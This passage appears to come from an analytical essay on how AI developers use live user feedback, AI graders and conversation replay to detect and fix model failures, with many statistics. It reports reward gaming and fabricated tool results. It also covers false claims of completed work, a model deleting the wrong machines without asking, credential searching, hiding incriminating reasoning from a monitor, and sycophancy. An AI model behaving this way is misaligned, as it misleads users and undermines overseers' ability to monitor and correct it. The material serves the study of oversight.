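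Companies have since begun to train on live conversations and update their models much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

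Composer also learned ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail the task. Cursor responded by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed the model making fewer and fewer edits.

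Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to fool, so each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. This is persuasive for code, which often visibly fails when it is wrong, but much less so when the model confirms a user's false belief. Rapid releases are also a concern. OpenAI took about two days after the rollout to recognise GPT-4o's sycophancy, and a company that released a version every five hours could train and release nine more in that time.

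*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes learning directly from what users type next. Users reply more often than they leave ratings, but they also reply warmly to flattery, so more of this data would not remove the bias toward it.

### Graders with the same blind spots

A developer who distrusts users' ratings can have an AI grader score the answers instead. That creates a second loop if the grader has the same weaknesses as the model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to grade other models' answers and found that each grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models. When the grader and the model it was grading made the same mistake, the grader marked the wrong answer as right. The effect could be serious in medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based grader may give high scores to clinical text with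 errors that GPT models systematically fail to recognise.

Adding more graders helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* graders' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine graders were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar graders would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The best single grader did about as well as the panel or better on all three collections of sentences.

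Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included items they disagreed on, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But the result was similar when the graders compared two responses to a request, which is closer to judging an assistant.

A different type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with specialised decision models, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) examines another source of shared error, the information a grader sees. In the booking experiment, a grader that saw only the conversation, and not the record of the failed booking, would have been as easy to deceive as the user.

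Even a grader with different weaknesses loses value once developers train a model to satisfy it. Suppose a model produces two equally common faults, an obvious one that the grader catches 90% of the time and a subtle one that it catches 10% of the time. Training against the grader removes most of the obvious faults and none of the subtle ones. The figures are per 10,000 responses and leave out false alarms:

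| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle faults | 50 | 50 |
| All faults | 100 | 55 |
| Faults the grader flags | 50 | 9.5 |
| Estimate if recall is still 50% | 100 | 19 |

The model has improved, but by much less than the developer thinks. The grader's recall has fallen from 50% to 17% because it cannot detect most of the remaining faults. If subtle faults also receive higher scores, as they did in the booking experiment, they will become more common while the measured fault rate falls.

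Meta's reward model could lose value in a similar way. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot, and Han and colleagues suggest using it to block releases that users would like less. But Meta had not directly trained those ten versions to earn hearts. When it did train versions to earn them, the rate of hearts still rose, but helpfulness scores fell.

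### Remedies, and the case for keeping ratings

One remedy is to ask people to rate advice later, when they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (2025) compared models trained on immediate feedback with models trained on feedback that took simulated consequences into account. The first group got higher ratings at the time, but the second did better in hindsight and was more useful to people. Delayed feedback should help with bad purchases and regretted messages, but it would do little for the Claude users who still approved of the conversation after acting on a false belief. It is also slow to collect, and people harmed by the advice may not come back to give it.

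A developer can also keep an audit sample out of training and draw it at random from all conversations, so that it includes people who never rate anything. The grader that checks this sample should not be the one that supplied the reward. About 150 randomly chosen users would give a 95% chance of including at least one from a group that makes up 2% of the total, though somebody would still have to recognise the harm. Sending the model pairs of requests that differ only in how they describe the user would be more efficient. It would then be easy to see if the model advises a confident person against drugs but encourages a lonely one to use them.

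People with relevant expertise can then label the audit sample, but this is expensive. A good grader can reduce the number of labels needed, but Kohli cites a proof that if the grader is no more capable than the model it judges, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of reliable labels needed by more than half. A job that takes 2,000 expert labels would still take at least 1,000. Developers of the most capable models will often be in this position, because they have no stronger model to use as a grader.

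Experts cannot fully replace users, however. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines that may not reflect what ordinary people want. An expert reading a transcript may not know that a recipe failed or that the AI's advice was impossible to follow. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI considers ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

The evidence supports using ratings to find faults much more strongly than it supports rewarding whatever gets a thumbs-up. A developer can investigate a thumbs-down without training the model on it, and an unfounded complaint wastes only some time. Developers who do train on approval can limit the damage by counting hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, as Han and colleagues suggest. This should prevent most of the needless goodbyes, but it would prevent flattery only if the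 helpfulness score penalised it.

Removing ratings from the reward does not end the loop if the company still uses them to choose which version to release. If it repeatedly picks the best-rated of ten candidates, its models will also drift towards whatever its raters like, only more slowly. To prevent this, someone has to be able to reject the most popular version, which OpenAI's testers could not do in April 2025.

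## Replaying past conversations through the next model

OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o without estimating how often it would flatter people. The company has since developed *deployment simulation*, which replays the openings of past conversations through an unreleased model to forecast how that model will behave in use. Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using 20 categories of misbehaviour.

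### The procedure

Suppose a user planning a trip with GPT-5 asks, in their third message, what four nights at €137 will cost. GPT-5 answers, and the conversation continues. Later, OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.1 will behave with similar users.

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent traffic, and the hotel question comes up. It keeps the conversation up to and including that question, and deletes GPT-5's answer and everything after it.
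2. GPT-5.1 writes a new answer, in an environment that resembles the real product. The user never sees it.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. Staff add any new kinds to the list, settle on a grader prompt for each category and freeze the prompts. The share of answers that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders label real conversations with GPT-5.1, and staff compare the rates with the forecast.

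If OpenAI rewrote a grader's prompt after the release, it could not tell whether the model or the grader had caused a change in the rate. Freezing the prompts prevents this, but a grader's false alarms can inflate the forecast and the later rate equally, which would make the forecast look accurate.

Replay also gives the model few clues that it is in a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as evaluations, about the same share as of real conversations.

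### Which failures will become more common?

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's regular test of difficult prompts. The comparison covers only nine categories of disallowed content, such as hate and extremism, because the regular test has no prompts for the others. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly forecast whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

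Hateful content, for example, rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Replay forecast a smaller rise, from 12.2 to 20.2. It got the direction of change wrong only for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall from 56.2 to 37.8 but the actual rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. The forecast based on difficult prompts also got the direction wrong in that case.

The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and replay was right each time. But three of the five concern extremism, where the difficult prompts gave a rate of zero for every model and so could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. If smaller changes count as well, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

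### How common will they be?

Replay also forecasts the rate itself, which a set of deliberately difficult prompts cannot do directly. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 turns:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
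| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Across the three newer models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. If a failure occurs 10 times in 100,000 turns, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7. The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

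Replay predicted GPT-5.4's failure rates about as well as simply assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. Going by the study's published rates for the 20 categories, that assumption also had a median error of about 1.5, and its correlation with the real rates was 0.87, against 0.88 for replay. Much of the correlation comes from lasting differences between categories, since fabricated facts are common and extremist content is rare whichever model is used.

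The study's formal comparison had the same outcome. It scored each forecast by

−[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the forecast and *q* is the share of turns that the grader flagged after release. A lower score is better. Replay scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average.

Under this rule, an error in a common category counts more than an equally large error in a rare one. Replay's forecast was 2.5 times too low for fabricated facts and 21 times too low for calculator hacking, but the error on fabricated facts hurt its score more. Replay would have scored better than the other method if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have fallen much further behind if tool results, which it forecast very accurately, were excluded. Because the average depends so heavily on these two categories, it is weak evidence for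 either method.

Replay had a smaller error than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most, but a developer learns which rates changed only after the release. Selecting the categories with large changes afterwards also favors replay, because those are the ones where the no-change assumption was wrong. The assumption's real weakness is that it can never predict an increase. False statements about tools tripled with GPT-5.4, and of the two methods, only replay could have predicted this.

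### Preregistration and the later changes

Researchers *preregister* a study by publicly filing their predictions and statistical tests before seeing the results, so that they cannot adjust the predictions or tests to fit. Williams and colleagues preregistered their predictions for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model was released. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they filed new forecasts on April 20. They report that nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

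They then found an error in calculating the forecasts from the difficult prompts, and a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Each correction made replay look worse.

| Forecasts | Compared with no change | Compared with difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories (*p* = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
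| April 20, after release but before seeing the results | Better in 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | Better in 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

The *p*-values come from a sign-flip test. Each of the nine categories has a difference in score between the two methods, and there are 512 ways to assign a plus or minus sign to the nine differences. If the methods were equally good, all 512 would be equally likely. In the corrected analysis, 24 of them favoured replay at least as strongly as the real result did, which gives a *p*-value of 24/512, or 0.047. Before the corrections, 3 of them did, which gives 0.006.

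The March 6 forecasts were the only ones OpenAI could have used in deciding whether to release GPT-5.4, and they did not significantly beat either alternative. The April forecasts are better evidence that the improved simulation works, because the team could not fit them to results it had not seen. Outsiders cannot verify that the team had not seen the results, because the filing dates show when it made the forecasts but not when it first looked at the data. The corrected result narrowly passes the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcome.

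Nine of the 13 large changes used to compare forecasts of direction also come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose forecasts the team made retrospectively. For GPT-5.4 alone, replay predicted the direction correctly in all four cases and the difficult prompts in two. It is therefore plausible that replay forecasts direction better than difficult prompts do, but the evidence comes from few cases. When little has changed, the study's results give no good reason to prefer replay's estimates of rates to last month's figures.

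### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 might have answered the hotel question by opening its web browser, typing in 4 × 137, and replying as though it had searched for the price. The user would get the right total, €548, but a false impression of where it came from. OpenAI calls this *calculator hacking* and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

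In GPT-5.1, this problem reached the highest rate of any misalignment in OpenAI's results for the whole series. If OpenAI had audited simulated conversations before releasing that model, and not only in retrospect, it could have found the problem before any users did. This is an advantage of replay over a fixed set of tests.

Yet the replay forecast for the same behaviour in GPT-5.4 was badly wrong. It was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied a large drop, but the rate more than tripled.

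Auditors can notice a behaviour even if the simulation produces it less often than the real product does, as long as it appears sometimes. Forecasting the behaviour's rate is harder, because the simulation has to produce it as often as the real product does.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations change between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. If *r*(5.4→5.2) is the failure rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations that began with GPT-5.2, and *r*(5.4) is its rate in real use, then

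*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The left side is the forecast's total error. The first ratio on the right compares the same model in the same environment on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations. The second compares replay with deployment on the new conversations, so it measures the effect of the environment. If the old conversations provoked failures half as often as the new ones but the replay environment doubled the failure rate, the two effects would cancel and the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

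For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in conversations can therefore explain only a small part of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software running the model differed from the software in the real product, and they say they have since fixed this.

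That is encouraging, because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask next month. It can also measure the environment's error before a release by replaying the current model's conversations through that same model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but not all of those for misaligned behaviour.

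### Agents and simulated tools

The hotel question needs at most one tool, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single task. Each result depends on files, servers and other programs that have changed since the original conversation, and OpenAI cannot restore all of them. Running an unreleased model on live systems would be reckless because it could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

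Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response. They gave it four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical command can get an identical result, including any temporary network failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a closed container where the simulator can execute commands that need no outside connection;
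- a searchable database of past commands and the responses they received;
- access to network services that lets it read data but not change anything.

The test of the simulator used records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. A judge based on GPT-5.4 received the opening of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

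This is a big improvement, but the result depends on how well the judge can spot a simulation. The researchers refined the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, and a different judge might detect clues that this one missed. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for two models, and it misidentified the simulation as the real run 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 and 42.6% of the time for GPT-6 Astra. A simulation can also look realistic but leave out an occasional error message that would have led an agent to misbehave. It is therefore more reassuring that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in real use and when replayed on its own Codex tasks.

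However, the sample includes only tasks for which OpenAI had the complete code, so it may under-represent work that depends mostly on outside systems, which is also the hardest kind to simulate.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI now reports replay results when it releases a model. For GPT-5.5, it warned that the estimates were imperfect because both the traffic and OpenAI's own processing drift over time. The commentator thezvi wrote in *GPT 5.5* that the results mixed regressions with large improvements, but were "a wash overall" compared with a replay of the old model.

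Comparing a new model's failure rate in replayed conversations with the old model's rate in production can mislead, because the simulation's errors affect only the replays. If the simulation produces half as many failures as the real product, a new model that fails as often as the old one will seem to fail half as often. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared replays of both models, which removes such errors if they affect both models equally. This gives a fair idea of whether a failure will become more common, but how common it will be is less certain.

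OpenAI found four statistically significant changes in ChatGPT. Disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, while poor responses on mental health would fall by roughly 40%, concealed uncertainty by 10%, and false claims of completed work by about 30%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons. With about 20 categories, chance alone could produce up to two such changes, so one or two of the four may not be real.

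The replay of GPT-5.6 showed no calculator hacking. Given the forecast for GPT-5.4, this result is reassuring only if the improved simulation reproduces the behaviour in a model known to have it.

OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much that the new production rates were no longer comparable. It promises to do better in future. Improving the method is worthwhile, but a developer that changes it before every check never builds up a record of accurate forecasts. The developer could avoid this by keeping the old graders and software and running them once more after the release.

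OpenAI checked one forecast about agents against real use. Replaying employees' coding tasks had indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's use inside the company. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking.

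OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious actions and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to be due to chance. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

Part of the fall may also come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. A fabricated test result may therefore go unnoticed, although a deleted database is visible whatever the model writes.

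Astra also seemed to suspect a test more often. Its reasoning mentioned the possibility in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI notes that several different models produced the original traffic, so the simulation may not be the cause of the higher rates. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. Suspicion that the models didn't write down could still explain the difference.

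### What replay cannot find

Replay is a poor way to look for very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Replaying more conversations requires only more computing time, but finding the rarest disasters still takes tests designed to provoke them.

Failures that come with new features are harder for replay to find, and more computing does not help. Replay found calculator hacking because people were already asking questions that triggered it. If a new model could make purchases, the old conversations would contain few requests to buy anything, so a tendency to order the wrong item would not show up. People also give a more capable model harder jobs, which old conversations may not include. The GPT-5 series changed gradually, so its results are weak evidence of how well replay would work after a sudden jump in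 capability.

Replay also misses failures that build up over many turns, because it generates only one answer and the earlier ones come from the old model. If the new model tended to end eight turns in a row with the same offer, as in Sheahan's example, the replay would show only one of them. A model that flattered a user from the first message might also change how the rest of the conversation developed, which the replay would not show. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but their graders checked only the last turn for failures, so the experiments did not test for this kind of pattern.

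OpenAI tests some of this with simulated users, played by models that respond to whatever the assistant says. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of safe answers in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Experiments with real users showed no increase in bad answers. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the test may exaggerate the danger, or the affected conversations may be too rare for the experiments with real users to detect. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

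## Whether patterns found in use lead to lasting training fixes

The fastest remedies for a failure pattern are usually the least durable. The table compares six remedies, with rough time estimates based partly on the cases described earlier.

| Remedy | Time to take effect | What it reaches | How the fault can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the previous version | About a day | Everything that differs between the versions, good or bad | The next release has the same fault |
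| Add an instruction to the system prompt | Hours | Only products that use that prompt | Somebody edits the prompt, or the model ignores it |
| Remove a feature | Hours to days | Only conversations that used the feature | The model keeps a habit it learned for the feature |
| Filter the training data | Weeks to months | Every product built on the next model | The filter misses some examples, or new data contains more |
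| Change a reward signal | Weeks to months | Every product built on the next model, including behaviour nobody meant to change | A later reward outweighs the change |
| Add an evaluation | The next release | Nothing, unless someone holds back a model that fails | The test becomes too easy or stops resembling real use |

Fast remedies mainly give developers time to train a lasting fix. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but it still had to train the next model not to flatter people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

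OpenAI gave its earlier coding models extra prompt instructions to be careful with users' files, but has since trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them. In a test where users' own changes appear among the files during a task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for leaving those changes alone, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Trained caution works even in products whose owners write their own prompts, which may be worth a slightly lower score. But it covers only mistakes that somebody thought to train against. That same month, users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files through a different mistake.

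Filtering works best when a program can detect the fault. OpenAI could search its fine-tuning data for the word "goblin", but a filter for flattery needs a grader, which will make errors.

An evaluation is useful only if a bad result changes what the developer does. On OpenAI's test of gory content, the share of acceptable answers fell from 80% with GPT-5.5 to 71% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the decline, noted that it applies extra protections for users it believes are under 18, and released the model.

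### How the next model inherits a known fault

Developers often start training the next model before they know what is wrong with the current one. GPT-5.5 inherited the goblin problem this way. Suppose a company releases a model every eight weeks and spends 14 weeks on the final training and testing of each. Users get model A in week 0, and in week 8 engineers trace a fault in it to a reward signal. By then model B is due for release, and model C is six weeks into its final training and testing.

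| Model | Final training starts | Release |
|---|---|---|
| B | 6 weeks before A's release | Week 8 |
| C | Week 2 | Week 16 |
| D | Week 10 | Week 24 |

By week 8, B is ready for release and C has been training on the faulty reward for six weeks. D is the first model that can avoid the faulty reward from the start, so users may encounter the fault for 24 weeks. The engineers could restart C and delay its release, or try to train the habit out of C near the end. Finding the cause in week 1 would have kept C from starting with the faulty reward, but week 3 would have been too late.

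Even D can pick up the habit if its training data includes answers that A or B wrote. Real schedules can also be tighter than this one. Williams and colleagues began sampling GPT-5.2's conversations only 29 days after they began sampling GPT-5.1's.

### Production rates from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4

The best public evidence on whether known faults decline comes from the same study, which applied the same graders to successive models in real use. These are some of the rates per 100,000 turns:

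| Pattern | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless requests for confirmation ("confirmation hacking") | 45.0 | 17.6 | −61% |
| False claims of background work | 16.0 | 8.3 | −48% |
| False claims of completed work | 256.0 | 259.1 | +1% |
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 206.8 | +218% |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 | +220% |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 | +155% |

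Rates rose in 13 of the 20 categories and fell in 7. The changes in the table are too large to be explained by sampling chance, except for the tiny change in claims of completed work. Among the rest, the evidence is weakest for background work, where about 32 of 200,000 turns were flagged for GPT-5.2 and 58 of 700,000 for GPT-5.4. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur about three times in 1,000.

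Williams and colleagues do not say which patterns OpenAI had tried to train out of GPT-5.4. The rise in false statements about tools could come from a failed fix, a fault nobody worked on, or a side effect of other training. The table shows that tracking a pattern does not ensure its decline, but it cannot show that any particular fix failed.

Rates also vary while a single model is in use, and the GPT-5.4 figures come from just two weeks in March 2026. False flags make real changes look smaller. If the grader for needless confirmations wrongly flagged 10 in every 100,000 turns from each model, the true rate fell from about 35 to 7.6 per 100,000, or by 78%.

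In December 2025, three months before it released GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 had two of these habits, asking for needless confirmations and using its browser as a calculator ("calculator hacking"). The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) included both in its checks before release. Needless confirmations had fallen by more than half, but calculator hacking had more than tripled. Calculator hacking had peaked in GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.2 seems to have lost most of the habit before some of it came back in GPT-5.4.

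For nine kinds of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues give rates for four models in a row. Four of them show how different the paths can be:

| Cases per 100,000 turns | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
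| Unsafe answers on self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The rate of hateful content fell 53% with GPT-5.2 but returned to its earlier level with the next model, so a developer who checked only after GPT-5.2's release might have considered the problem half solved. Only the rates of non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm fell from each model to the next, and the fall in self-harm is small enough that it could be due to chance.

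Emotional reliance is a more awkward case because OpenAI's test showed improvement while behavior in real use got worse. GPT-5.4 did better than earlier models in all of the company's simulated conversations on mental health, including those with users who were becoming dependent on the assistant. By OpenAI's later figures, the share of unacceptable answers in those conversations fell from 4.7% with GPT-5.2 to 1.5% with GPT-5.4, but in real use the rate of encouraging reliance rose two and a half times.

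Both results can be right. A model could learn to resist a simulated user who begs it to be their only friend while becoming more clingy in ordinary chats. Whatever the reason, a developer who looked only at the test would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

### Fixes that developers have measured

OpenAI later published results from training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's answers in conversations representative of real use and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI reports that on a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its thinking model. In early A/B tests, flattery was 69% less prevalent among free users of the standard model and 75% less among paying users.

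The A/B tests are good evidence that GPT-5 flattered people less than GPT-4o, since they ran both models on live traffic at the same time and graded a random sample of answers. They are weaker evidence that the reward signal caused the drop, because the two models differed in many other ways. OpenAI also does not say whether the same grader supplied the reward and scored the A/B tests. If it did, it would have missed any flattery in the tests that it had missed in training.

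These results also do not show whether the improvement lasted. OpenAI later made GPT-5 warmer, and flattery is not one of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues measured.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5's thinking model not to invent results when a tool failed, as its predecessor, o3, sometimes did. OpenAI gave the new model tasks it could not complete, for instance because a tool was broken or an image was missing, and rewarded it for saying so. With broken browsing tools, the share of deceptive answers fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for the new model. With missing images, it fell from 87% to 9%.

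Seven months later, in tests with tools that always failed, GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2. This shows that a large improvement in tests of one model does not guarantee that its successors will do as well. It does not prove that the earlier fix stopped working, because most tools work in ordinary use and OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.4 had the same training.

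### Mental-health conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing model answers and others by rating responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three measures of the result:

| Subject | Fall in faulty responses in real use | Faulty responses in a difficult test, before and after | Fall in undesired responses, as rated by clinicians |
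|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 73% → 8% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% → 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% → 3% | 42% |

(The first two measures compare the update with an earlier version of GPT-5, and count any response that did not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o.)

All three measures improved in every subject, so the gains are unlikely to have come from one biased grader. The clinicians' ratings are especially useful because they do not depend on an AI judge, although two clinicians rating the same response agreed only 71 to 77% of the time.

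It is less clear how much the training contributed. OpenAI introduced other safeguards over the same period, such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models, and it credits both the new model and the safeguards for the fall in faulty answers about self-harm. It also doesn't state a comparison group for the real-use figures.

The reported reductions may also rest on few cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of a million messages would contain about 100. If 20 of those had received faulty answers before the update, a 65% fall would leave seven. OpenAI acknowledges that when conversations are this rare, small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly.

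It also warned that later measurements might not be comparable, and the figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are not, because they cover only thinking models and count faults per 100,000 turns of all kinds. The rise in emotional reliance between those models therefore doesn't mean that the October improvement in the default model disappeared.

A fix in one product may not carry over to another. In July 2026, OpenAI compared its new voice model, GPT-Live-1, with the existing one. The new model scored higher on handling requests about illicit behaviour (0.97, up from 0.74) but lower on emotional reliance (0.82, down from 0.88). The drop is more worrying because OpenAI had built the test around cases that the existing voice models handled badly, which should have favoured the new model.

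### Anthropic's work on relationship advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) follows one failure pattern, sycophancy, from conversations to training. Anthropic took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. Spirituality had a higher rate, 38%, but far fewer conversations. Relationships accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations, so Anthropic worked on relationship guidance.

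Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back against its advice, and in 9% of the others. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% for other topics. Anthropic used these conversations to write artificial ones, in which users criticised Claude's first answer or gave it a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them.

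More frequent pushback explains very little of the difference between subjects. If pushback raises the rate of sycophancy from 9% to 18%, six more conversations with pushback in every 100 would add only about half a percentage point to the overall rate, and the gap is 16 points. Hearing only one side of a quarrel is probably a bigger cause, and the artificial conversations covered some of that too.

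Anthropic then gave its models the openings of real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new training data contributed, because much else changed between the two models and it had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the data.

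Building the test from old failures may also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on one request in ten, independently. On a test made up only of requests the old model failed, the new one will fail just a tenth of the time, although it is no better overall. The bias is smaller if the old failures came from several models, as Anthropic's did, but only a random sample of later conversations would remove it.

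OpenAI's tests of factual errors have the same weakness, but they also check for errors beyond the ones users flagged. The company gives new models conversations in which users flagged a false statement. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, but made only slightly fewer errors overall in the same conversations. A developer who counted only repeats of the flagged errors would overestimate the improvement.

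OpenAI reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on the flagged conversations, with about the same reduction on two other sets of prompts. Since the gain was not confined to cases that users had reported, it looks like a general improvement. OpenAI also says in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that improving on evaluations built from observed failures led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures.

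### What would show that a fix has lasted

To show convincingly that a training fix lasted, the grader has to stay the same. In April 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text. Such requests do not break its rules. By July, GPT-5.5's score was 1.000, but OpenAI had merged the test with the one for harassment, and the score may also come from a newer version of GPT-5.5.

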